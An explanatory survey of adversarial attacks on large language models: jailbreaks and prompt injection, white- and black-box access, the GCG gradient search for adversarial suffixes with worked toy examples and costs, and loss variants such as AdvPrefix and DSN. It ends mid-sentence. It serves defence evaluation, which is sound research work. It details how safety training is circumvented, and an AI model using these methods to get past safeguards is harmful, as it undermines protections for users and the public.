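# Adversarial attacks on large language models: how the main methods work, how they are rebuilt and what improves them

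## What an attack on a language model consists of

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on these programs and train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. An adversarial attack is an input designed to get past this training or to make the model do something its operator did not intend. Some attacks are ordinary prose that a person found by trial and error. Others come from a search program that tries thousands of inputs and keeps the most promising ones. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey last updated in May 2026, covers 272 papers on attacks, defences and tests.

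### Tokens, templates and refusals

Software first cuts any text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes the tokens so far and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ for the probability of the next token given the first $n$. A reply of $H$ tokens then has the probability

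$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

Suppose a user asks for a poem about tea, and the model gives the opening tokens "Sure", "here" and "is" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. In many automated attacks, the attacker chooses a target response, usually the opening of a compliant answer, and searches for an input that makes it likely. The usual measure is the token-forcing loss, the negative natural logarithm of the target's probability. It is about 1.02 in the tea example and falls towards zero as the target response becomes certain. Targeting only the opening is often enough because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues observed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023).

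A chat application wraps the user's words in a template before passing them to the model: a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The user controls only the text inside their own turn, which makes an attack harder. Carlini and colleagues point out that some earlier work let the attacker write the tokens immediately before the model's output, which is much easier than controlling the output when a fixed marker comes in between.

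Language models learn to refuse requests through training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then on examples of instructions and answers, and then on human preferences, which reward some outputs and discourage others. This makes a refusal the most likely response to a forbidden request, but it does not necessarily remove the model's ability to answer, and a different input can shift the probabilities back. Zou and colleagues consider their results consistent with an earlier conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that a model remains open to adversarial prompts if training weakens a behaviour without eliminating it.

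*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of why refusals fail, proposes two causes. The first is "competing objectives". A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. If the user tells the model to open with an enthusiastic phrase, training has rewarded following such harmless instructions, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. When the researchers replaced the enthusiastic phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. The second cause, "mismatched generalization", arises because general training covers a much wider range of text than safety training. A model may have learned a text encoding or a rare format well enough to follow instructions in it without ever having seen a refusal in it.

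Wei and colleagues then built attacks on these two principles and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all models from early 2023. The test prompts included 32 from the developers' own red teaming, in which they had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour before release. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of all the test prompts. This is good evidence that the two principles are useful for finding attacks, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the model. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood and the two causes as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the second cause and tests whether attack techniques that fail on their own succeed when combined.

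### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone who has hidden instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf, diverting it from the user's task. As a harmless example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for any model summarising it to write the summary in French. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for example by leaking private data or sending emails they never approved.

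People in the field use these terms inconsistently. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it for jailbreaks. His criterion for prompt injection, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. By that test, a user who types hostile text into somebody's translation app is also carrying out prompt injection. According to the security vendor Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used industry lists, OWASP's and MITRE's, instead classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Readers comparing success rates therefore need to check which attack each figure refers to.

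Prompt injection is possible because the user's request and the web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The template's markers indicate who is speaking, but models also seem to infer this from style. Willison summarises an experiment in which researchers reworded injected text so that it looked less like the writing a model associates with a given role. The meaning stayed the same to a human reader, but the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

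### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, internal states and gradients, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A gradient estimates how the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly, which the attacker can use to choose edits. With grey-box access, the attacker sends inputs and gets back output probabilities, which show whether an edit helped even when the visible answer is still a refusal. (Nasr and colleagues call this setting "blackbox with logits", where logits are the raw scores behind the probabilities.) With black-box access, the attacker gets back only the generated text, as in an ordinary chat window, so two failed attempts may look identical even if one came much closer to succeeding.

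Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge records a success within a stated number of attempts. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, all of which make errors. Definitions of success also vary. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, whatever its accuracy. Carlini and colleagues searched the output for words from a list. Zou and colleagues counted an answer if the model had made a reasonable attempt at the task, and for Google's PaLM-2 they sampled eight answers and recorded a success if any one qualified. Hong and colleagues conclude that a success rate depends on the model, defence, sample of requests and judge as well as the attack.

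### The loop under most attacks

Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop common to these methods: propose, score, select and update. A harmless example is a search for twenty tokens that, when placed after a question about the weather, make a model begin its reply with "Ahoy, captain". A string that an attacker finds by search and appends to a request is called an adversarial suffix.

The search starts from arbitrary tokens. It proposes a batch of variants, each with one or two tokens changed, and scores each one, for instance by the token-forcing loss on "Ahoy, captain". It selects the variant with the lowest loss, makes it the current suffix, and repeats until the model outputs those words or the budget runs out. The main families of attack carry out these steps differently.

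| Family | Propose | Score | Select and update | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Gradients suggest token swaps | Loss of each candidate | Keep the best swap and recompute | White-box |
| Gradient-free search | Random or genetic changes to the text | Output probabilities or a judge's rating | Keep a pool of good candidates and vary them | Grey-box or black-box |
| Attacker models | A language model writes a new prompt after seeing earlier attempts | Usually a judge's rating | Show the attacker model its best attempts, or retrain it on the scores | Black-box suffices |

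The best-known gradient search is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues divide the methods slightly differently from the table. They count most attacker models as a form of search, but treat reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to retrain the attacker model's weights, as a separate family. They also count human attackers as a family. Contestants in a competition they ran followed the same loop, proposing the changes themselves. They wrote a text, watched an AI agent react to it, kept what worked and then shortened it, because the scoring took off a point for every token.

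In a transfer attack, the attacker runs the loop on a surrogate, a model they can inspect or query freely, and then tries the result on the target model. This lets an attacker use a gradient-based method against a commercial system that returns only text.

The loop describes almost any trial-and-error procedure, but it is useful for interpreting results. An attack can improve because its proposals are better, its score tracks success more closely, or it runs for more iterations. If a new attack changes all three at once and has a higher reported success rate, that result doesn't show which change was responsible.

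### From images to text

Research on adversarial attacks began with models other than language models. In 2013 and 2014 two research groups, Biggio's and Szegedy's, showed that small, deliberate changes to an input could make a neural network misclassify it. Images were easy to attack because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount. An attacker computes the gradient, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours a misclassification, and repeats. According to Nasr and colleagues, such algorithms needed little computation and broke proposed defences far more reliably than any human could.

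People wrote the first chatbot jailbreaks by hand, and users began sharing ones for ChatGPT on social media soon after its release. One of the most popular, DAN, had the model play a character under a dense set of rules. In others, the user claimed to be a researcher who needed examples of harmful output. These jailbreaks took ingenuity to write and were hard to study systematically.

Automated attacks on text lagged because tokens are discrete. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a small step along the gradient usually doesn't produce a valid token. An attacker with white-box access can avoid this problem by optimising the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, which Zou and colleagues found relatively trivial. But the resulting vectors generally don't match any actual tokens, so they can't be entered through public interfaces, which accept only text.

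In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues ran two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety tuning. The better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases with known solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, emit a very unlikely token, then tested whether the attacks could find any input with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6%. So the attacks were weak, at least on GPT-2, the only model on which the brute-force search was practical. The researchers then adjusted the pixels of images given to models that accept both images and text, and these attacks succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text optimiser would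 break text-only models too.

GCG supported this a month later. It made Vicuna-7B reproduce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt, an optimiser from 2020. On the looser task of getting the model to comply with a harmful request in any words, the scores were much closer, at 99% for GCG and 95% for AutoPrompt. On that task, an older search method was already strong enough for Vicuna once it had a suitable target response, though on the more resistant Llama-2-7B-Chat GCG scored 56% and AutoPrompt 45%. Zou and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers had been looking at a different problem. Most text attacks had aimed to fool classifiers, where an edit counts only if it preserves the text's meaning. That requirement rules out gibberish, which is a valid attack on a model that should refuse if it gets the model to comply.

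Automated attacks have been less successful against language models than against image models. Nasr and colleagues describe the attacks on language models as slow, expensive and dependent on heavy tuning, and say that expert humans routinely outperform them.

### Why researchers publish attacks

Attack papers come from universities and from the companies whose models are under attack. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. Researchers publish attacks mainly because a defence can only be tested against attacks that somebody knows how to run. When a weak attack fails, the result looks the same as if the defence were strong, as the experiment on Vicuna showed. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that the purpose of the work is to evaluate defences better, rather than to produce better attacks.

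Researchers have disagreed about how much to disclose. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their results and withheld the exact prompts of their strongest attacks. Zou and colleagues informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and left the full adversarial prompts out of the paper, but released the code that generates them. They conceded that the material could help people get harmful content from public models. They argued that the added harm was small "for the time being" because the technique is simple, any determined team would have found it, and hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating. They expected the risks to grow as models began to take actions on their own.

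Nasr and colleagues likewise admit that others could misuse their attack algorithm, but argue that withholding it would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Their results support this concern about defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 they tested, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. How much publication helps attackers is harder to establish, and on that point the case for openness rests on the researchers' judgement.

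## Choosing suffix tokens with gradients

GCG, the white-box search of Zou and colleagues, changes one suffix token at a time. It is the reference point for most later work on adversarial suffixes. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, calls GCG the canonical attack of its type and compares the agents' designs with it and about 30 other published methods.

### The loss and the search problem

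Write $x_{1:n}$ for the full input, including the template and the suffix, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ for a target response of $H$ tokens. The token-forcing loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

Zou and colleagues use a target opening that agrees to the request and restates it, such as "Sure, here is a poem about tea". They also considered targeting a complete answer or just the word "Sure". A complete answer would tie the search to one wording when many others might be more likely under the model. "Sure" alone would leave the topic open, so the search could succeed by finding an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke.

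Only the suffix may change. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of suffix positions and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the attacker has to solve

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}} \in \{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}).$$

To compute the loss of one suffix, the attacker appends the target to the input and runs the model forward once, which gives the probability of every target token without generating any text. But there are too many suffixes to test them all. Vicuna and Llama-2, the models in the white-box experiments, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing only one token allows 20 × 31,999, or about 640,000, possible swaps. Zou and colleagues found that trying every swap and keeping the best typically works well but takes too much computation in most settings, so GCG approximates this procedure with less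 computation.

### One iteration

GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of $V$ numbers with a one at the token's index and zeros everywhere else. A model normally gets a token's embedding, the vector it computes with, by looking up a row in a table. A lookup has no gradient, but Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2026) that multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding and does have a gradient.

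One forward and one backward pass then give a number $g_{i,v}$ for every suffix position $i$ and every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is the rate at which the loss would change if the entry for $v$ at position $i$ increased slightly. A real swap raises that entry from zero to one and lowers the current token's entry from one to zero. If the loss changed at a constant rate all the way, the loss after the swap would be

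$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \leftarrow v}) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}.$$

The last term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so GCG can rank the tokens there by $g_{i,v}$ alone. At each position it keeps the $k$ tokens with the most negative values. Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 256, which gives a shortlist of 5,120 swaps across 20 positions, less than 1% of the 640,000 possible swaps.

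GCG then draws a batch of 512 swaps from the shortlist. For each swap, it picks a random position and then a random token from the 256 listed there, so the top-ranked token is no more likely to be tested than the 256th. It runs the model on all 512 altered suffixes, computes their exact losses and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. The next iteration starts by computing a new gradient at that suffix. In the published algorithm, the best candidate always replaces the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

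### A worked example

Suppose the request is "Name a drink", the target is the single word "tea", and the suffix has two positions. The vocabulary has five tokens, and each token's embedding is one number instead of the usual thousands: "the" is 0, "cup" is 1, "kettle" is 3, "warm" is −1 and "leaf" is −2. Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings at the first and second positions, and suppose the loss is

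$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = 0.2 + 0.5(a-1)^2 + 0.05(b+4)^2.$$

The search starts from the suffix "the the", where the loss is 1.5 and "tea" has a probability of $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. There, the slope of the loss is −1 in $a$ and 0.4 in $b$. Multiplying the slope by a token's embedding gives the token's one-hot gradient. Because "the" has an embedding of zero, this gradient is also the estimated change in the loss from replacing "the" with that token. With $k = 2$, the shortlist contains "kettle" and "cup" for the first position and "leaf" and "warm" for the second.

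| Swap | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kettle" in first position | −1.5 | 3.0 | 5% |
| "cup" in first position | 0.5 | 1.0 | 37% |
| "leaf" in second position | 0.7 | 0.9 | 41% |
| "warm" in second position | 1.1 | 1.15 | 32% |

The estimates rank "kettle" first, although it is the worst of the four swaps and doubles the loss. They also rank "cup" ahead of "leaf", although "leaf" is better. The estimated loss for "kettle" is negative, which is impossible for a loss of this kind. An attacker who relied on the estimates would choose "kettle" and cut the probability of "tea" from 22% to 5%.

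If GCG's batch covers all four swaps, both errors show up in the forward passes and the suffix becomes "the leaf". A second iteration puts "cup" in the first position, which lowers the loss to 0.4 and raises the probability of "tea" to 67%. None of the other 24 possible suffixes does better.

### Why the gradient is not enough

"Kettle" fails because its embedding is far from that of "the". The estimate is accurate only very close to the current token, and replacing a whole token is usually a large step. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that language models mishandle, identifies this weakness in GCG and its predecessors and says they compensate by testing large batches.

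*TAO-Attack* (2026) explains more specifically that the estimated change in the loss depends on both how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction and how far it moves the embedding. A distant token in a poor direction can therefore rank above a nearby token in a good one. Zou and colleagues themselves call the gradients "highly noisy".

GCG can tolerate this noise because it uses the true loss to choose which swap to make. The ranking can be wrong as long as the shortlist contains enough swaps that lower the loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces GCG's computed gradient with a predicted one, which can also be inexact, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

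But the exact test only covers swaps from the shortlist. If the best token at some position ranks 300th by gradient, GCG won't try it in that iteration. The method therefore still depends on what Cardoso and colleagues call its operative assumption, that a token's gradient value predicts how swapping it in will change the loss.

### From HotFlip to GCG

Nearly every part of GCG existed before 2023. The one-hot estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a character-level classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. *HotFlip* looked for character changes that raised the loss on the correct topic. In a story about Soweto, changing one letter took the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech".

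HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible character change at every position from one forward and one backward pass. An exact comparison would need a forward pass for each change. To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which builds on several partly changed texts in parallel, and scored each text by adding up the estimated effects of its changes. Using these estimates alone, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic.

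Replacing whole words was harder, largely because Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to preserve the sentence's meaning. Under that rule, they could construct adversarial examples with one or two changed words for only 41 movie reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. GCG has no such rule and can choose from the whole vocabulary.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a few tokens that would cause the same error when placed in front of any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs and used it to shortlist the top tokens for each position. Working from left to right, they kept the versions of the trigger with the lowest actual loss on the batch. Three words found this way cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Zou and colleagues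 credit AutoPrompt with the step of computing the exact loss for several candidates, but Wallace and colleagues had used a version of this step a year before AutoPrompt.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed *AutoPrompt* to study what language models learn from general training, not to attack them. It searches for words that help a model fill in a blank correctly. With these words in the prompt, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of movie reviews with 91% accuracy, without any further training. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one position in the prompt, shortlists $k$ tokens by their gradients on one batch of examples, runs $k$ forward passes on a separate batch and keeps the best token. Using a separate batch prevents a token from being chosen just because it suits the examples used to shortlist it.

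*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, the better of the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried on Vicuna. ARCA searches for a prompt and an output together, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. Like AutoPrompt, it updates one position at a time and tests the top candidates exactly, but it estimates which candidates are best by averaging the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, whereas AutoPrompt uses only the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues conjectured that averaging would reduce noise and make the estimate more accurate for distant tokens. In their tests on GPT-2, averaging did better than using the gradient at the current token.

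ARCA also corrects a problem that arises when the search changes the output. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects the tokens after it, but not how likely the token itself was given the text before it, so the gradient of the model's log-probability is zero for the last output token. ARCA computes the missing part exactly with a forward pass and adds it to the estimate. GCG doesn't have this problem because its target stays fixed.

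### Searching all positions at once

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that its batch contains swaps from all positions, while AutoPrompt first chooses a position and tests replacements only there. HotFlip also compared changes at every position, so GCG in effect combines HotFlip's wide search with the exact test used by HotFlip's successors.

Zou and colleagues compared the two methods by having each try to make a model reproduce 100 harmful strings, one at a time. The strings came from a collection of 500 that average 16 tokens. Each method controlled the entire 20-token user message and ran for 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step. An attempt succeeded only if the output matched the string exactly, so nobody had to judge whether the output was harmful.

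| Method | Exact matches, Vicuna-7B | Average loss, Vicuna-7B | Exact matches, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

PEZ and GBDA are continuous relaxations, which search over mixtures of tokens or probabilities for each token. Neither produced an exact match on either model, although Zou and colleagues ran each from 16 random starting points per string and kept the best result.

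As the previous section showed, GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt was smaller when the model only had to comply with a request in its own words. On Llama-2, the advantage grew again when one suffix had to work for many requests. GCG suffixes optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. On Vicuna, both methods reached 98%.

A plausible reason for GCG's advantage is that AutoPrompt can use a whole step on a position where no swap helps much. In the "tea" example, AutoPrompt limited to the first position would choose "cup", end the step with a loss of 1.0 and miss the better swap in the second position.

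The settings may also have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. With $k$ at 256, a single position has only 256 shortlisted tokens. If AutoPrompt drew its 512 candidates from that position's list in the same way as GCG, at least half of its forward passes in each step were repeats. A larger $k$ might have narrowed the gap somewhat.

*Claudini* provides an independent check, using a different task and giving every method the same computing budget. Each method had to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, using a 15-token suffix and no other text. Random targets test the search itself, because there is no refusal to overcome and no meaningful phrase to exploit. The table gives each method's design and its average loss over five open models.

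| Method | Where it takes the gradient | Positions open in one step | What determines the swap | Average loss in *Claudini* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (2017) | Current token | All | Estimate | Not tested |
| Universal triggers (2019) | Current token | Each in turn | Exact loss | 8.23 |
| AutoPrompt (2020) | Current token | One | Exact loss | 9.24 |
| ARCA (2023) | Average over random tokens | One | Exact loss | 7.11 |
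| GCG (2023) | Current token | All | Exact loss | 4.43 |

GCG had a lower loss than AutoPrompt on all five models, so its advantage isn't limited to Vicuna and Llama-2 or to harmful strings. Tuning doesn't seem to explain the advantage either, since an automatic search for better settings lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, a much smaller difference than the 4.81 between GCG and AutoPrompt. PEZ and GBDA again did badly, with average losses of about 11.

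The comparison with ARCA is less clear. ARCA had a lower average loss than GCG on both Gemma models, though its results on the larger one varied widely between targets. The test also fixed the output, whereas ARCA can search for a prompt and an output together. Zou and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a version of ARCA that searched all positions might improve on GCG.

All of these results come from fairly small models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested GCG on open models of several sizes and found that it succeeded less often on larger ones. The paper attributes this to the more complex loss landscapes of larger models, where a search that takes only the best next step is more likely to get stuck.

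### What a run costs

Almost all of GCG's cost comes from testing candidates. A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each takes 256,000 evaluations. *Claudini* uses a standard approximation for the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications, in a forward pass. It is twice the number of model parameters times the number of tokens, counting both input and target. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens, the full run takes

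$$256{,}000 \times 2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 100 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

A processor that sustained $10^{14}$ operations per second would need about an hour for this, to produce one suffix for one request.

Computing the gradients adds very little compute. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so one gradient takes about as much as three evaluations. The 500 gradients in a run take about as much as 1,500 evaluations, or 0.6% of the compute used to test swaps. Without gradients, trying all 640,000 swaps in a single step would take two and a half times as many evaluations as GCG's entire run.

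The compute required also depends on the length of the text. In *Claudini*'s test, the suffix and target together are 25 tokens long, so a standard GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about $9 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, just under the limit of $10^{17}$ for each method. Optimising one suffix for many requests takes much more compute because GCG has to calculate every candidate's loss on each request. With 25 requests of 100 tokens, the total could reach $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. The actual total is lower because the algorithm starts with one request and adds another only once the suffix works on all the earlier ones.

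## Changing the objective of the search

GCG searches for a suffix with a low token-forcing loss, but a low loss often does not give the attacker a useful answer. Several later attacks therefore change what the search minimises.

### Why a low loss can still end in failure

For *AdvPrefix* (2024), Zhu, Amos and colleagues ran GCG 800 times against Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and labelled every response by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Suffixes with a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals, but more of the replies stopped after the opening or continued with something useless, such as a joke. The failure rate stayed above 80% even at the lowest losses.

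The researchers then skipped the search, wrote the target opening into the model's reply themselves and let the model continue. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. A better optimiser could not have fixed this, because supplying the opening is already equivalent to a loss of zero. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 1.1, which began with the target opening more than 60% of the time and then finished the reply harmlessly.

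These results qualify the earlier observation that models tend to keep complying once they have begun. Llama-2 still refused outright in 72% of GCG attacks with the usual target. Gemma-2 did so in only 4%, but gave incomplete or off-target answers in 85%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to correct themselves after a compliant opening.

The fixed opening can also be unnatural for the model. Llama-3 usually begins an answer with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When the researchers dropped "Sure" from the targets, GCG reached lower losses, and success rates stayed the same or rose slightly.

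A deeper problem is that one string stands in for many acceptable answers. If $Y$ is the set of all responses that would satisfy the attacker, the ideal loss for an input $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ideal}}(x) = -\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because $Y$ contains too many responses. The token-forcing loss replaces $Y$ with the set of responses that start with the chosen opening. If the request is for a poem about tea and the opening is "Sure, here is a poem about tea", this set leaves out a good poem introduced by "Here are some verses". It also includes a response that follows the opening with "Actually, I'd rather not."

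*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness, which it calls token shift. The loss weights all target tokens equally, so it can be low even when the first token is very unlikely, provided the later ones are likely. For a target of ten tokens, suppose one suffix gives the first token a probability of 1% and each of the others 99%, while another gives every token 62.5%. Both have an average loss of 0.47 per token, and both give the whole target a probability of about 0.9%. But many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The second suffix then produces the target every time, while the first almost certainly produces something else.

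In a pilot experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and tested 50 suffixes every 25 steps. The suffix with the lowest loss was never the most successful, either overall or among the 50 from the last step. This confirms the mismatch between loss and success but doesn't show that token shift causes it. The failures that Zhu and colleagues counted after a successful opening need another explanation.

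### Extra weight on the first token

The simplest repair for token shift is to count early tokens more heavily. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, do this with a margin loss. Let $z_i(v)$ be the model's raw score for token $v$ at position $i$ of the reply, and $y_i$ the target token there. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} w_i \max\Big(0,\; \max_{v \neq y_i} z_i(v) - z_i(y_i) + 5\Big),$$

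with $w_1 = 5$ and every other weight equal to 1. A position stops contributing once the target token leads its nearest rival by 5, so the search can turn to the positions that still fail.

Cakar and colleagues used this loss in a continuous relaxation that replaced GCG's token search, and they also obtained results with the ordinary loss. Their comparison with GCG therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. Geisler and colleagues give the first of 128 tokens five times the weight of the last, but say that the differences in performance were not pivotal.

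### Openings chosen for each model

AdvPrefix keeps the idea of forcing an opening but chooses the opening for each model and request. Other language models, without safety training, write many candidates. A good candidate has to be one after which the attacked model tends to give a full answer, and one that the model is fairly likely to produce in the first place. Zhu and colleagues estimate the former by writing the candidate into the model's reply, sampling 25 continuations and having a judge rate them. If $A(c)$ is the success rate for candidate $c$ and $x_0$ is the starting input, the method in effect looks for a low value of

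$$-\log p(c \mid x_0) - 20 \log A(c).$$

Longer openings usually have a higher $A(c)$ but are less likely, and the factor of 20, which the researchers tuned on separate data, sets the balance. The search can then aim at one opening or at a set $C$ of four, in which case it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}(x) = -\log \sum_{c \in C} p(c \mid x).$$

This has the same form as the ideal loss, with a small set of openings in place of all acceptable answers.

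Zhu and colleagues kept GCG's search fixed at 1,000 iterations with 512 candidates each. The table gives success rates for 20-token suffixes.

| Model | Usual target | One chosen opening | Four chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13% | 55% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17% | 45% | 60% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11% | 42% | 40% |

Using four openings clearly helped only on Llama-3.1. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 55% to 70% with one chosen opening, but only from 13% to 16% with the usual target. On Gemma-2, the longer suffix did not help with the usual target. A stronger search helps little unless the objective is close to what the attacker wants. The paper's headline figure, a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, comes from a setting where GCG generated the entire prompt instead of a suffix.

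The same judge helped choose the openings and scored the final results, which could favour the new method, but the gains in the whole-prompt setting were also large under three other judges. Geisler and colleagues independently tested AdvPrefix on Llama 3 8B with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with its own judge model, and found that it raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 70%.

AdvPrefix's advantage over GCG seems to depend on the search having enough time. In *NonTextual Target Attack*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) stopped both attacks on Llama-3 after 100 iterations. The attack success rates, measured with the HarmBench judge, were 17% for AdvPrefix and 24% for GCG. With each method's default settings, they were 74% and 41%.

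### Suppressing refusals

Acceptable answers vary widely, but refusals tend to use a few stock phrases. Zhou and colleagues' attack, DSN, therefore adds a penalty for refusal phrases to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSN}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}.$$

Let $R$ be a list of refusal phrases, and let $q_{r,i,j}$ be the probability of the $j$-th token of phrase $r$ if the phrase starts at position $i$ of the reply. The penalty is then

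$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\sum_{r \in R} \sum_i \sum_j \log(1 - q_{r,i,j}).$$

Reversing the sign of the token-forcing loss would also discourage these phrases, but the reversed loss has no lower limit. Cutting a refusal token's probability from 1% to 0.01% would lower the loss by another 4.6, although the token was already unlikely. The search could use its whole budget on such changes. With the formula above, the same cut only lowers the penalty from 0.01 to 0.0001, so the target response still influences the search.

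DSN uses GCG's token search but also puts more weight on early target tokens, so a comparison with GCG measures the combined effect of two changes to the loss. A judge that checks for refusal phrases will favour an attack optimised to avoid them, whether or not the answer is useful. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine several judges. They report that DSN outperforms earlier attacks and that its suffixes transfer to black-box models.

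TAO-Attack contrasts a response it wants, $y^+$, with one it wants to avoid, $y^-$. In outline, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^+ \mid x) + \alpha \log p(y^- \mid x).$$

At first, $y^-$ is a refusal. Once the model begins to comply, the attack switches to penalising replies that only appear to comply. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, these failures became more common as the loss fell. TAO-Attack also changes how the search picks candidates, so its overall success rate doesn't isolate the effect of its loss.

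### Attention and internal activations

Another group of objectives uses quantities from inside the model. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, start from attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. They noticed that attacks succeed less often when the model attends strongly to the system prompt. Their loss therefore rewards attention to the suffix:

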